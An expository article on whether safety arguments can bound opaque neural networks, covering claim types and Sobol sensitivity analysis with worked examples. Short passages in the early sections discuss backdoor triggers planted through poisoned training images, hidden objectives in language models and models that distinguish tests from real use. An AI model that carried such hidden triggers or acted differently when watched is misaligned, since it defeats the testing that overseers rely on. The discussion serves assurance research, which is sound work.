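# Can safety arguments bound the behaviour of AI models that cannot be explained?

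## What must a safety argument show about a model nobody can explain?

A safety argument, which most industries call a safety case, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing adopted it after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this history to a change in regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the company that builds or runs the system has to work out how to meet it and argue that it has.

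Engineers now want to write such arguments for systems that contain machine-learned models. A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. For large networks, nobody can give more than fragments of a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of which internal computations produce a behaviour and why. A model without such an account is opaque. Engineers therefore need to know whether they can put a trustworthy limit on what an opaque model will do.

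One of Habli and colleagues' example safety arguments concerns a satellite with an onboard neural network that picks out wildfires in images and alerts a ground station. The top claim is that the alert service is sufficiently safe. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so a lower claim requires the alert service to identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures in the area of interest. Other claims require it to locate each fire to within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire's start. False alarms draw crews away from real fires, so the argument also limits them to the existing service's average of 52 a month. Evidence, such as test results on images of known fires, supports the lowest claims.

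Arguments tend to be weak at the links between these layers. For example, they may not explain why 95% is enough, or why the test images should resemble what the satellite will photograph next August. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, separate a measured claim from the useful claim an engineer wants to draw from it. For the satellite, the measured claim might be that the network found 970 of 1,000 test fires, and the useful claim that it will find at least 95% of real ones. They want a stated theory to justify the step, and a record of every doubt about it, which whoever makes the argument must either refute or accept as a remaining risk.

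A well-structured safety case does not guarantee that a system is safe. Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. They also concede that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

### The form of a quantitative claim

For a model f, the basic claim is

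P[f(X) fails] ≤ ε over the operating domain, with confidence 1−α.

Every part of what a safety argument must show takes work to define precisely. Suppose a car's emergency brake uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

A safety argument must first define failure. A network that misses a pedestrian in one video frame and detects the same person in the next has probably done no harm. A sensible definition of failure is that a pedestrian stands in the car's path and the network does not flag the person in time for the car to stop. Whether "f(X) fails" therefore depends on both the input and the output, and somebody has to know the right answer to judge it. The input X is a list of d numbers, and d can be huge. A single two-megapixel colour image contains six million numbers.

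The operating domain is the set of inputs and conditions that the claim covers, such as city streets at under 50 km/h, by day or night, without snow. The top-level claim in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act physically, also specifies the version of the system and of the model, the distribution of tasks and the criteria for acceptable risk. The version matters because a retrained network is a different function f, and evidence about the old one may not apply to the new one.

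The input distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up within the domain. If it changes, the failure probability can change even though the model stays the same. Imagine that the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 after dark and 1 in 100,000 by day. If 10% of encounters happen after dark in summer, the overall failure probability is about 1 in 9,200. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the failure probability rises to about 1 in 2,500, and a claim with ε set at 1 in 5,000 that was true in summer becomes false.

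The tolerance ε is the highest failure probability the claim allows, and engineering cannot settle it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice a social and political matter, since some people bear the risk and others may get the benefit. For catastrophic failures in aviation, the usual figure is below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. A brake would more naturally have a limit per encounter.

The confidence, 1−α, concerns the evidence and doesn't directly measure the risk on the road. In classical statistics, it describes a procedure. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with α = 0.05, at least 95% of the resulting upper limits would be at or above the true failure probability. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a degree of belief, so someone who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty.

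On their reading, a small doubt about a claimed failure rate can matter far more than the rate itself. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the brake fails at most once in a billion encounters, and can offer no limit for the remaining 5%. If ε is the claimed rate and α is the doubt, the probability of failure at the next encounter could be as high as (1−α)ε + α, which is about 0.05 for any very small ε. A very small ε is therefore useful only with an equally small α or some argument about how bad things could be if the main argument is wrong.

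### Three kinds of claim about one brake

The formula above expresses a *rate claim* that the network misses at most 1 pedestrian in 5,000 when encounters are distributed as they are on real streets. Because this is an average, the claim could be true even if the network missed every person in a wheelchair after dark, as long as they made up fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters. Failures are also likely to be concentrated among rare inputs. Habli and colleagues describe a simple score for how much an input resembles the rest of the data, which correlates with the probability of misclassification.

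A *worst-case claim* is that, for every input x in the operating domain, f(x) does not fail. It does not depend on how inputs are distributed, so a single counterexample refutes it, however improbable. Engineers often narrow the domain to make such a claim manageable, for instance to all versions of a given street image with up to a certain amount of haze. The choice of disturbance matters. In one comparison of image classifiers that Habli and colleagues report, which one performed best depended on the amount of haze.

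An *absence claim* is about the inside of the model, for example that the network contains no hidden trigger. Somebody might have tampered with the training images so that a particular sticker on a lamp post switches pedestrian detection off. Whether the network contains such a trigger is a latent property, which the observed outputs may not reveal. If no test drive passes the sticker, a tampered network and a clean one can produce identical test records.

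For large language models, the usual worry is a hidden objective, a goal that affects the model's behaviour only in some circumstances. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same argument about hidden objectives in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They consider behavioural testing sufficient for limits on bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present, but not for showing that hidden objectives or deception are absent. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible result that behavioural tests can find violations, but their results may fit several hypotheses about what lies inside the model. Deployment itself could be the trigger, rather than a special input such as a sticker, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found it increasingly common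 for models to distinguish tests from real use.

These claims cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. If a worst-case claim is true, the rate claim holds with ε = 0 for every distribution on the domain. The sticker is also harmless, provided that the domain includes streets with the sticker in them. A rate claim gives much less assurance against the sticker, which adds nothing to the failure probability until someone puts it up, and then the distribution has changed. The absence claim implies neither of the others, since a network that nobody tampered with can still miss people in the dark.

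People make absence claims mostly because worst-case claims, which cover the same danger, are hard to write down. No formula picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, and "helpful, and never harmful" is even harder to define for a system that writes text or runs software. When nobody can define failure for every input, evidence about what the model contains looks more attractive.

### Opaque even with the weights in hand

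Opacity and secrecy are different problems. If a company keeps an ordinary program's source code secret, outsiders cannot read it, but its authors still understand it. A neural network can be opaque even when its developer has published every weight, because anyone can inspect the numbers but nobody can say what most of them are for.

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets them read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an output. Seth and Sankarapu use a five-step scale, with documentation and partial access between these two levels and a deeper level beyond white-box access. They find that independent evaluators currently work mostly near the black-box end. A developer may therefore be able to use a method that needs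 the weights when an auditor cannot.

White-box access is useful even without an explanation, because a computer can calculate limits on a network's output from weights that nobody can interpret. Suppose one unit of a network outputs max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its output cannot exceed 0.9, which it reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. That limit holds for every permitted input, whether the unit responds to wheels, shadows or nothing we can name. Extending this calculation to a whole network is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that formal methods can verify networks of low dimension but not those of the size and complexity that matter in practice, which also lack a formal specification to verify them against.

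### Does high confidence need understanding?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that "testing is not enough: we need to know how the system works". They reason that critical systems need failure rates far below anything people meet in everyday life, and that testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs in any feasible time. Conventional engineering therefore draws its confidence from near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. In their view, learned components offer no such understanding. Their weights come from training on examples, and we can only hope that a network which does well on those examples will do well on all similar ones. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the network as an untrusted black box and have something else check it.

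Their best evidence comes from aviation. They report no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The accidents came from flawed requirements. Nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic trim system was behind two fatal crashes.

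That record is strong evidence that understanding a system can make it safe, but weaker evidence that nothing else can, because aviation also relies on conservative designs and heavy investment in assurance, and the record contains no comparison with opaque components held to the same standard. It also shows that engineers can know exactly how their code works and still be wrong about what it should do.

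An example from Bloomfield and Rushby suggests that a safety argument may need less understanding of a system than one might expect. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its core does not hold enough fissile material. This argument is far stronger than any estimate of how a meltdown might unfold, yet it rests on one fact about the design and requires almost no knowledge of what goes on in the core. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby rank a proof that critical defects are absent above statistical testing, in principle, because the proof covers all conditions. Both arguments bound a system's behaviour without giving the kind of mechanistic explanation that would satisfy someone who studies neural networks.

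In the more recent *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) shifts the requirement towards what developers, assessors and decision makers understand about a system's behaviour, the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. He warns that collecting evidence is not the same as understanding it. Even when software has a proof of correctness, people still need to know whether the models behind the proof are valid. He also accepts simplifications that are strictly false if they are true enough for the purpose.

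Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn this into a method and try it on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The decision maker must be able to explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the decision, the way it is framed, the system in its setting and the safety justification. They devised tests of this understanding but have not yet given them to anyone. The method does not list a complete account of the network's internal computations among the things to be understood, and they find that understanding our inability to understand a very advanced AI may itself be useful. The method therefore seems to allow for a decision maker who thoroughly understands a bound and its assumptions but understands very little about the model.

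The opposing view is that measured reliability can be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective, grant that it has merit and describe a continuum between it and their own. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that people in software engineering have rarely proved their systems correct and instead work until the result is good enough for its purpose. She wants "sufficient correctness", with a threshold of confidence that rises as failures become more serious and as humans become less likely to notice and step in. Because generative AI is statistical, she argues, any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic.

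Counting a known kind of bad output can expose a hazard and show whether a repair helped, even when nobody can explain the model. In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, a model trained to recommend sepsis treatment proposed a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians with the same patients. The researchers changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it. That lowered the figure to 8%, which is still well above the clinicians' 3%. Counting these changes could not find hazards that nobody had thought to look for.

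*CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating the performance of learned components, applies the statistical approach to data from real operation. The component runs in shadow mode, where it processes real data but has no safety-relevant effect on the system. The framework keeps a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each kind of situation in the operating domain. For the imaginary brake, separate estimates would prevent good daytime figures from hiding the misses after dark. Rare situations provide few data, so their estimates stay uncertain the longest.

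Much of the disagreement depends on ε. Seth and Sankarapu criticise behavioural evidence but think it is often adequate for well-specified properties with moderate consequences. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, this approach looks hopeless because a fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night would need more than a year to cover a billion hours, and any retraining would change the model under test. Besides counting failures, an engineer can measure or compute a good deal about f without explaining the network, starting with how much each input contributes to the variation in its output.

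## What do Sobol indices measure, and how are they computed?

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. The variance is the average squared distance between the output and its mean as the inputs vary. A Sobol index is the share of this variance due to one input or a set of inputs. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proved the theorem that allows this division and proposed an algorithm that estimates sensitivity by random sampling. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on opaque models.

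### Splitting the output into effects

The theory assumes that the inputs X₁, …, X_d vary independently, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, and that the output f(X) is a single number with finite variance. For the imaginary brake, f(X) could be a detection score that rises with the network's confidence that a pedestrian is present.

The decomposition is built from averages. Its first term, f₀, is the mean output. The effect of a single input is

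fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ] − f₀,

which is how far the average output moves from f₀ when we know Xᵢ and average over everything else. The interaction of two inputs is whatever their separate effects leave unexplained:

fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ(Xᵢ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ) − f₀.

Interactions of three or more inputs follow the same pattern, up to one that involves all d. Adding every term gives back the original function:

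f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(X₁, …, X_d).

The decomposition has 2^d terms, one for each subset of the d inputs. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) traces it to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work, and people often call it the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition.

The sum holds by construction, since the last term is defined as the remainder. What makes it useful is that every term except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Take two different terms, such as f₁ and f₁₂, and average their product over X₂ first. The term f₁ does not involve X₂ and stays fixed, while f₁₂ averages to zero, so the product does too. Independence matters here because it means that averaging over X₂ works the same way whatever value X₁ has. All such products vanish, and the variances therefore add up:

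Var f(X) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d,

where each V is the variance of the matching term.

The *first-order index* of an input is the share of the variance that comes from its separate effect:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var f(X) = Var(E[f(X) | Xᵢ]) / Var f(X).

The *total index*, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced in 1996, also includes every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var f(X).

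Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned Xᵢ, and Tᵢ is the share that would remain, on average, if we learned everything except Xᵢ. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) shows that the first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. An interaction of three inputs, for example, is counted in none of the first-order indices but in three of the total indices. If a model has no interactions, both sums equal 1.

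### A worked example

Suppose the brake's detection score is Y = 2X₁ + X₂X₃, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance. X₁ is +1 by day and −1 at night. X₂ is +1 if the pedestrian wears light clothes and −1 if they wear dark clothes. X₃ is +1 for a dark background and −1 for a light one. The product X₂X₃ is +1 when the pedestrian stands out from the background and −1 when they blend into it.

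The score is 3, 1, −1 or −3, each with probability 1/4. Its mean is 0 and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If we know only X₁, the average score is 2X₁, which has variance 4, so S₁ = 4/5 = 0.8. If we know only whether the person wears light or dark clothes, the average score is 0 either way, because the background is equally likely to raise or lower the score. So S₂ = 0, and by the same reasoning S₃ = 0. The remaining variance of 1 comes from the interaction between clothes and background, so the total indices are T₁ = 0.8 and T₂ = T₃ = 0.2. They add up to 1.2, which is the function's mean dimension, the average number of inputs that act together, weighted by the variance they produce.

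A plot of the score against clothing would show no trend, yet changing only the clothing always moves the score by 2. If an engineer saw that S₂ = 0 and decided to run every test with pedestrians in light clothes, dark backgrounds would appear to make people easier to detect, which is the opposite of the truth for anyone in dark clothes. For this reason, analysts use first-order indices to rank inputs and total indices to decide which inputs they can ignore, as Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) explain in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*.

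The indices depend on both the model and the input distribution. If 99% of encounters happened by day, X₁ would hardly vary, T₁ would fall to about 0.14, and T₂ and T₃ would rise to about 0.86. The formula for the score would be the same, and nightfall would still lower it by 4. A safety argument that uses a Sobol index therefore has to include the input distribution, as it does for a failure rate.

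### Estimating the indices from queries

Nobody can work out these averages by hand for a neural network, but a formula that Michiel Jansen published in 1999 makes the total index easy to estimate:

Tᵢ × Var f(X) = ½ E[(f(X) − f(X′))²],

where X′ is a copy of X with a fresh random value for input i. To see why it holds, fix all the other inputs. Then f(X) and f(X′) are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. Half of it is the variance that input i causes with the others fixed, and averaging over the others gives the numerator of Tᵢ.

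The estimation has three steps:

1. Draw N random inputs from the distribution for the operating domain, run the model on each, and calculate the variance of the outputs.
2. Make d altered copies of each input, with a new random value for a different one of its d components in each copy, and run the model on all of them.
3. For each component, average the squared change in output over the N pairs, halve the result, and divide it by the variance from step 1.

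In the example, redrawing the clothing changes its colour half the time. When the colour changes, the score changes by 2, so the squared change is 4 and the average over all redraws is 2. Half of that is 1, and dividing by the variance of 5 gives 0.2, as before.

The procedure uses N runs for the original inputs and Nd for the copies, or N(d+1) in total. With another N runs, on a second set of inputs, the analyst can also estimate the first-order indices. The replacement values in step 2 then come from this second set, so each altered copy shares only component i with one input in that set. The more similar the outputs of these pairs are, the larger Sᵢ is. Estimating a separate index for every subset of inputs takes many more runs, about 2^d × N according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025).

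Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total index, including Jansen's. The results of earlier comparisons had often depended on the choice of test function, so they randomized the test functions, the input distributions, the number of inputs (3 to 100) and the number of model runs (10 to 1,000). Jansen's estimator was among the best at ranking the inputs and at getting close to the true indices.

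Reusing model runs can also correlate the errors in the estimates. In the three steps above, the output for each original input enters the estimates for all d components, so one extreme output can distort them all in the same direction. Hoyt and Owen wanted to estimate the sum of the total indices, where such errors add up. They found that for some functions it was more efficient to draw fresh pairs for every component, even though this takes 2Nd runs.

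Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed Sobol indices for a tiny network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Using 65,536 sample points, they identified glucose, body mass index and age as the most important inputs. They then trained new networks to check the ranking. A network with those three inputs and insulin reached about 80% accuracy on test data, close to the original's 82.5%, while one with the other four inputs reached about 69%. This is decent evidence that the ranking identified useful inputs, although the test set had only 200 patients. They considered the method practically impossible to apply to the larger networks that process images, because the number of runs grows with the number of inputs.

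### Masking parts of an image

One way round this problem is to analyse fewer inputs. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* to find which parts of an image were responsible for a classifier's decision. They divided the image into an 11 × 11 grid and gave each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1. A region with a 1 kept its original brightness, a region with a 0 turned black, and values in between darkened it partly. They treated these 121 numbers as the inputs and the classifier's score for the chosen class as the output, and used Jansen's estimator to calculate a total index for each region. With N = 32, they needed 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs for one image.

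The total indices can reveal regions that matter only in combination. In one picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered only if an eye was visible.

Fel and colleagues tested the method in several ways:

- **Pointing.** They checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object. On the Pascal VOC image collection with a network called ResNet50, it did so 89.6% of the time. RISE, an earlier black-box method, managed 86.4% with about 8,000 runs per image, and always pointing at the centre of the image managed 69.6%.
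- **Deletion.** They removed the pixels with the highest scores first and measured how quickly the classifier's score dropped. On 2,000 images, the Sobol method did better than RISE on all four networks they tried. On one of them it also narrowly beat the best method that needed white-box access.
- **Text.** They removed words from film reviews in a similar way. Here a much simpler method, which removes one word at a time, did better. Their random masks removed half of the words on average, which often destroyed the meaning of the review.

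The deletion test somewhat favours the method because it disturbs images much as the masks do. A later paper, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), replaced the Sobol index with another measure of statistical dependence and cut the number of runs needed for a given accuracy from N(d+2) to N.

The main limitation for a safety argument is that the variance comes from the masks. Drawing the 121 numbers independently satisfies the independence assumption, but it produces half-blackened images that a car's camera will almost never record. The indices help to explain one decision about one image, but they do not describe how the score varies across city streets.

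Engineers can choose inputs that are closer to real operating conditions. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) calculates Sobol indices for disturbances such as noise, rotation and changes in brightness. This needs only a handful of inputs, however many pixels the image has. The inputs can also be inside the model, as in *Beyond Importance* (2026), which applies Sobol-type analysis to components of transformers, the networks behind large language models.

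### Working from existing data

Jansen's formula requires an analyst to change one input and run the model again. This is impossible with only a log of past inputs and outputs, such as the records of a brake that ran in shadow mode. *Given-data estimators* work from such a log. To estimate the first-order index of one input, the analyst sorts the records into bins by that input's value. Within each bin, the input is nearly constant, so the output varies mostly because of the other inputs. The analyst averages the output's within-bin variances, divides that average by the output's overall variance and subtracts the result from 1.

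The method uses the same N records for every input, so the number of model runs does not grow with d. But practical versions estimate only first-order indices, because total indices need far more data. Applied to a log from the example above, they would give values near 0.8, 0 and 0, which would not show the analyst that clothing and background matter.

Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, found another problem with the usual practice of putting the same number of records in every bin. They tested it on a simple polynomial whose true indices they could calculate. When the inputs followed a bell curve, one estimated index was clearly too low even with 100,000 samples. This is because few records lie in the tails, so the outer bins have to be wide. The input still varies a good deal within a wide bin, and the estimator wrongly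 attributes the resulting variation in the output to other inputs. Using more bins reduces this bias, but it leaves fewer records in each bin and makes the estimate noisier. Equal-width bins worked better in this case because the outer ones held few records and had little weight in the average.

Portone and colleagues applied their improved estimator to neural networks that run on analogue chips. These chips use little energy, but they store each weight as an electrical conductance that is never exact. The inputs in this analysis were the errors in the weights, and the aim was to find which weights a manufacturer should store more precisely. Jansen's formula could not be used because nobody can choose the errors in advance.

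| | Satellite event detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights analysed | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Simulated sets of errors | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Output | Average predicted brightness of events | Share of 1,000 test images classified correctly |
| Weights with an index above the noise | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of those indices | 0.97 | 0.28 |

A true Sobol index cannot be negative, so any negative estimate is due to noise, and the spread of the negative estimates shows how large the noise is. To separate real effects from noise, they kept only indices more than four standard deviations above zero.

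The errors reduced the image classifier's accuracy from 88.9% to about 68% on average. The 1,205 weights that stood out are less than 1% of the total, so the manufacturer has relatively few to work on. But their separate effects account for only 28% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions and from weights whose individual effects were too small to detect, and first-order indices cannot show how much comes from each. For the satellite network, Portone and colleagues think 0.97 is probably too high, because noise adds up over 209 estimates and the figure would mean that interactions contribute almost nothing. They have not yet checked whether storing the selected weights more precisely reduces the variance as predicted.

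Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, instead fits a machine-learned model to the data and estimates the first-order indices from that model. She proves that the estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows, provided the inputs are independent.

### When inputs are not independent

Inputs in logged data are rarely independent. For example, people may wear darker clothes in winter, when more encounters happen at night. The decomposition is then no longer unique, and a Sobol index is no longer a share of the variance, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out. In an example from Cho and Joseph, Y = X₁ + X₂. If the two inputs are independent with equal variance, each has a total index of 0.5. If they are perfectly correlated, both total indices fall to 0, because once we know one input,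 the other adds nothing. Someone who ignores every input with a total index of 0 might therefore discard both.

Changing one input at a time also becomes a problem. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes a pair of inputs that can take only the values (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). When the first input is 1, the second cannot change without creating a combination that never occurs.

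The usual remedy is to calculate *Shapley effects*, which adapt a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. We learn the inputs one at a time, in some order, and record how much of the output's variance each new input explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders, divided by the total variance. In the example with Y = 2X₁ + X₂X₃, clothing explains nothing if we learn it before the background and a variance of 1 if we learn it afterwards. Its average contribution is 0.5, so its Shapley effect is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The background also gets 0.1, and the time of day gets 0.8.

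Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, whether or not the inputs are independent. If the inputs are independent, the effects split each interaction equally among its inputs and lie between the first-order and total indices. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, so when there are many inputs, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends randomly sampling orderings of the inputs.

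Shapley effects can credit an input with an effect it does not have. Suppose a brake's network uses the brightness of the scene and ignores the clock, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. If the output simply equals the brightness and both inputs follow bell curves, the clock gets a Shapley effect of 0.9²/2, or about 0.4. This makes some sense if the goal is to predict the output, because the time of day is a good clue to the brightness. Owen and Prieur argue that two perfectly correlated inputs should get equal shares because the output is equally a function of either. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the clock breaks needs a measure that gives the clock 0, because the network ignores it.

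*Proportional marginal effects*, which Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, give that answer by dividing the variance differently. In one of Cho and Joseph's examples, an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a Shapley effect of 0.20 because it is correlated with an important input, but a proportional marginal effect of 0.0000005. Cho and Joseph extend the method to noisy data and reduce the computation it needs by first discarding inputs that appear to have no effect. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, instead credit each input only with the variation that it does not inherit from other inputs. Their method requires a diagram of which inputs cause which, with no hidden common causes. Such a diagram would be very hard to draw for a city street.

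## Can a share of variance bound the chance of failure?

Suppose an engineer shows that a few inputs account for 99% of the variance in a model's output, and that the model behaves well across all values of those inputs. These results limit how often the model can fail, but only weakly, because variance is an average over all outputs and a failure may be a single output far from the rest.

### What variance alone guarantees

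Let the output Y have mean μ and variance σ², and suppose the model fails when Y is at least a above its mean. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with that variance:

P[Y − μ ≥ a] ≤ σ²/(σ² + a²).

To prove it, take any t ≥ 0. Whenever Y − μ is at least a, (Y − μ + t)² is at least (a + t)². The mean of (Y − μ + t)² is σ² + t², so the probability that Y − μ is at least a is at most (σ² + t²)/(a + t)². Choosing t = σ²/a minimises this ratio and gives the inequality. The same limit applies to outputs that fall at least a below the mean.

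With a margin of k standard deviations, the limit is 1/(1 + k²). A tolerance of 1 in 5,000 needs a margin of about 71 standard deviations, and one in a billion needs about 31,600. If the output followed a bell curve, 6 would be enough for one in a billion. Tightening Cantelli's inequality requires knowing more about the distribution, because some outputs reach the limit exactly. These outputs take only two values, μ + a and a value slightly below the mean.

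Suppose the brake's detection score lies between 0 and 1, averages 0.95 when a pedestrian is present, and causes a failure at 0.5 or below. To meet a tolerance of one in a billion this way, the score's standard deviation could be at most 0.000014, so the network would have to give practically the same score to every pedestrian.

Sobol indices improve the limit somewhat. If a group of inputs explains 99% of the variance, the gap between the output and its average given those inputs has a variance of only 0.01σ². The probability that this gap reaches 10σ is at most 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 101 for the original output. That could support a modest claim, but bounding the probability at one in a billion still requires a margin of about 3,160σ. These limits also assume that the engineer knows the variance, and an estimate from a sample can be wrong if the sample misses the rare outputs that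 matter most.

### A rare combination

Suppose a model has 36 independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Sixteen ordinary inputs each raise or lower the output by 0.25, so together they contribute between −4 and 4, with a variance of 1. The other 20 add 100 if they all equal 1 and nothing otherwise. An output above 50 counts as a failure.

The jump has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. It adds 100² × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0095, to the variance, which is less than 1% of the total. Each of the 20 inputs can affect the output only if the other 19 all equal 1, which has probability 2⁻¹⁹. When they do, it switches the output between two values 100 apart, which have a variance of 2,500. Its total index is therefore about 2,500 × 2⁻¹⁹, or 0.5%, compared with about 6% for each ordinary input.

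*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives 5% as an example of a threshold below which an analyst can treat an input as not influential. An engineer who used that threshold here would keep the 16 ordinary inputs and might fix the other 20 at 0. Tests run that way would never fail, but the real failure rate would still be about 950 times a tolerance of one in a billion.

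Anyone who can choose the inputs can set all 20 to 1 and cause the failure every time, just as someone who knew about the sticker could switch off the brake's pedestrian detection. Sobol indices give this combination almost no weight because it almost never occurs by chance.

The model's mean dimension is about 1.09, so it looks almost free of interactions. Hoyt and Owen estimated mean dimensions of 1.35 to 2.0 for the scores of a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They concluded that the network could have no meaningfully large interactions of 100 or more pixels. This is true of variance, because a mean dimension of 2 leaves at most about 1% of the variance for such interactions. But the jump in the example accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so a limit of this size doesn't rule it out.

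### What an index of zero proves

Jansen's formula makes an input's total index proportional to the average squared change in output when we redraw that input. Squares cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if redrawing the input never changes the output, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. In the 36-input model, every combination has a positive probability, so a total index of exactly zero would prove that the input has no effect. With continuous inputs, an input whose total index is zero could still affect the output. For example, a network could fail only when the brightness is exactly 0.5, which has zero probability of being drawn at random, but an attacker could choose that value.

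If an index is small but not zero, the probability that redrawing the input changes the output by at least a is at most 2Tᵢ Var f(X)/a². In the example, this bound is about one in a million for a jump of 100, which is exactly the true probability. For the bound to be one in a billion, the index would have to be about 0.0005%.

An estimate near zero proves much less. Suppose an analyst applies Jansen's method to the example with N = 10,000, which takes 370,000 runs. There is a 90% chance that none of these runs produces the jump, and then the estimates for all 20 inputs are exactly zero. If one run produces it, the estimate for one input will typically be about 0.5, roughly a hundred times too high. Hoyt and Owen explain that the error in these estimates depends on the fourth moments of the function, which rare, large outputs can dominate. Estimating one of the 20 indices to within about 10%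 would take around 100 million pairs of runs.

### Analysing the failure itself

One repair is to analyse a different output. The *failure indicator* equals 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, illustrate the change with a river behind a dyke. Instead of asking which inputs influence the water level, the analyst asks "Which inputs influence the occurrence of a flood?" This is called *target sensitivity analysis*. If p is the failure probability, the indicator has variance p(1 − p), and the first-order target index of an input is

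Var(P[failure | Xᵢ]) / (p(1 − p)).

In the earlier three-input example, where the score was 2X₁ + X₂X₃, suppose the brake fails only at the lowest score, −3, which requires night and a pedestrian who blends into the background. The total target indices are then 2/3 for all three inputs, because the failure depends on all of them, whereas the total indices for the score were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

The change is much larger in the 36-input model:

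| | Each of the 16 ordinary inputs | Each of the 20 jump inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total index of the output | 6% | 0.5% |
| Total target index | 0 | 50% |
| First-order target index | 0 | 0.0001% |

The total target indices identify exactly the inputs that cause the failure. The first-order indices are nearly useless here because no single input has much effect without the other 19. Il Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they summed three independent inputs that followed bell curves. As they made failure rarer, the interaction of all three accounted for more of the indicator's variance.

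Target indices still do not bound the failure rate, because dividing by p(1 − p) removes the rate from the result. If the jump needed 10 inputs, the model would fail about once in 1,000 runs, and if it needed 30, about once in a billion. In both cases, each jump input would have a total target index of about 50%.

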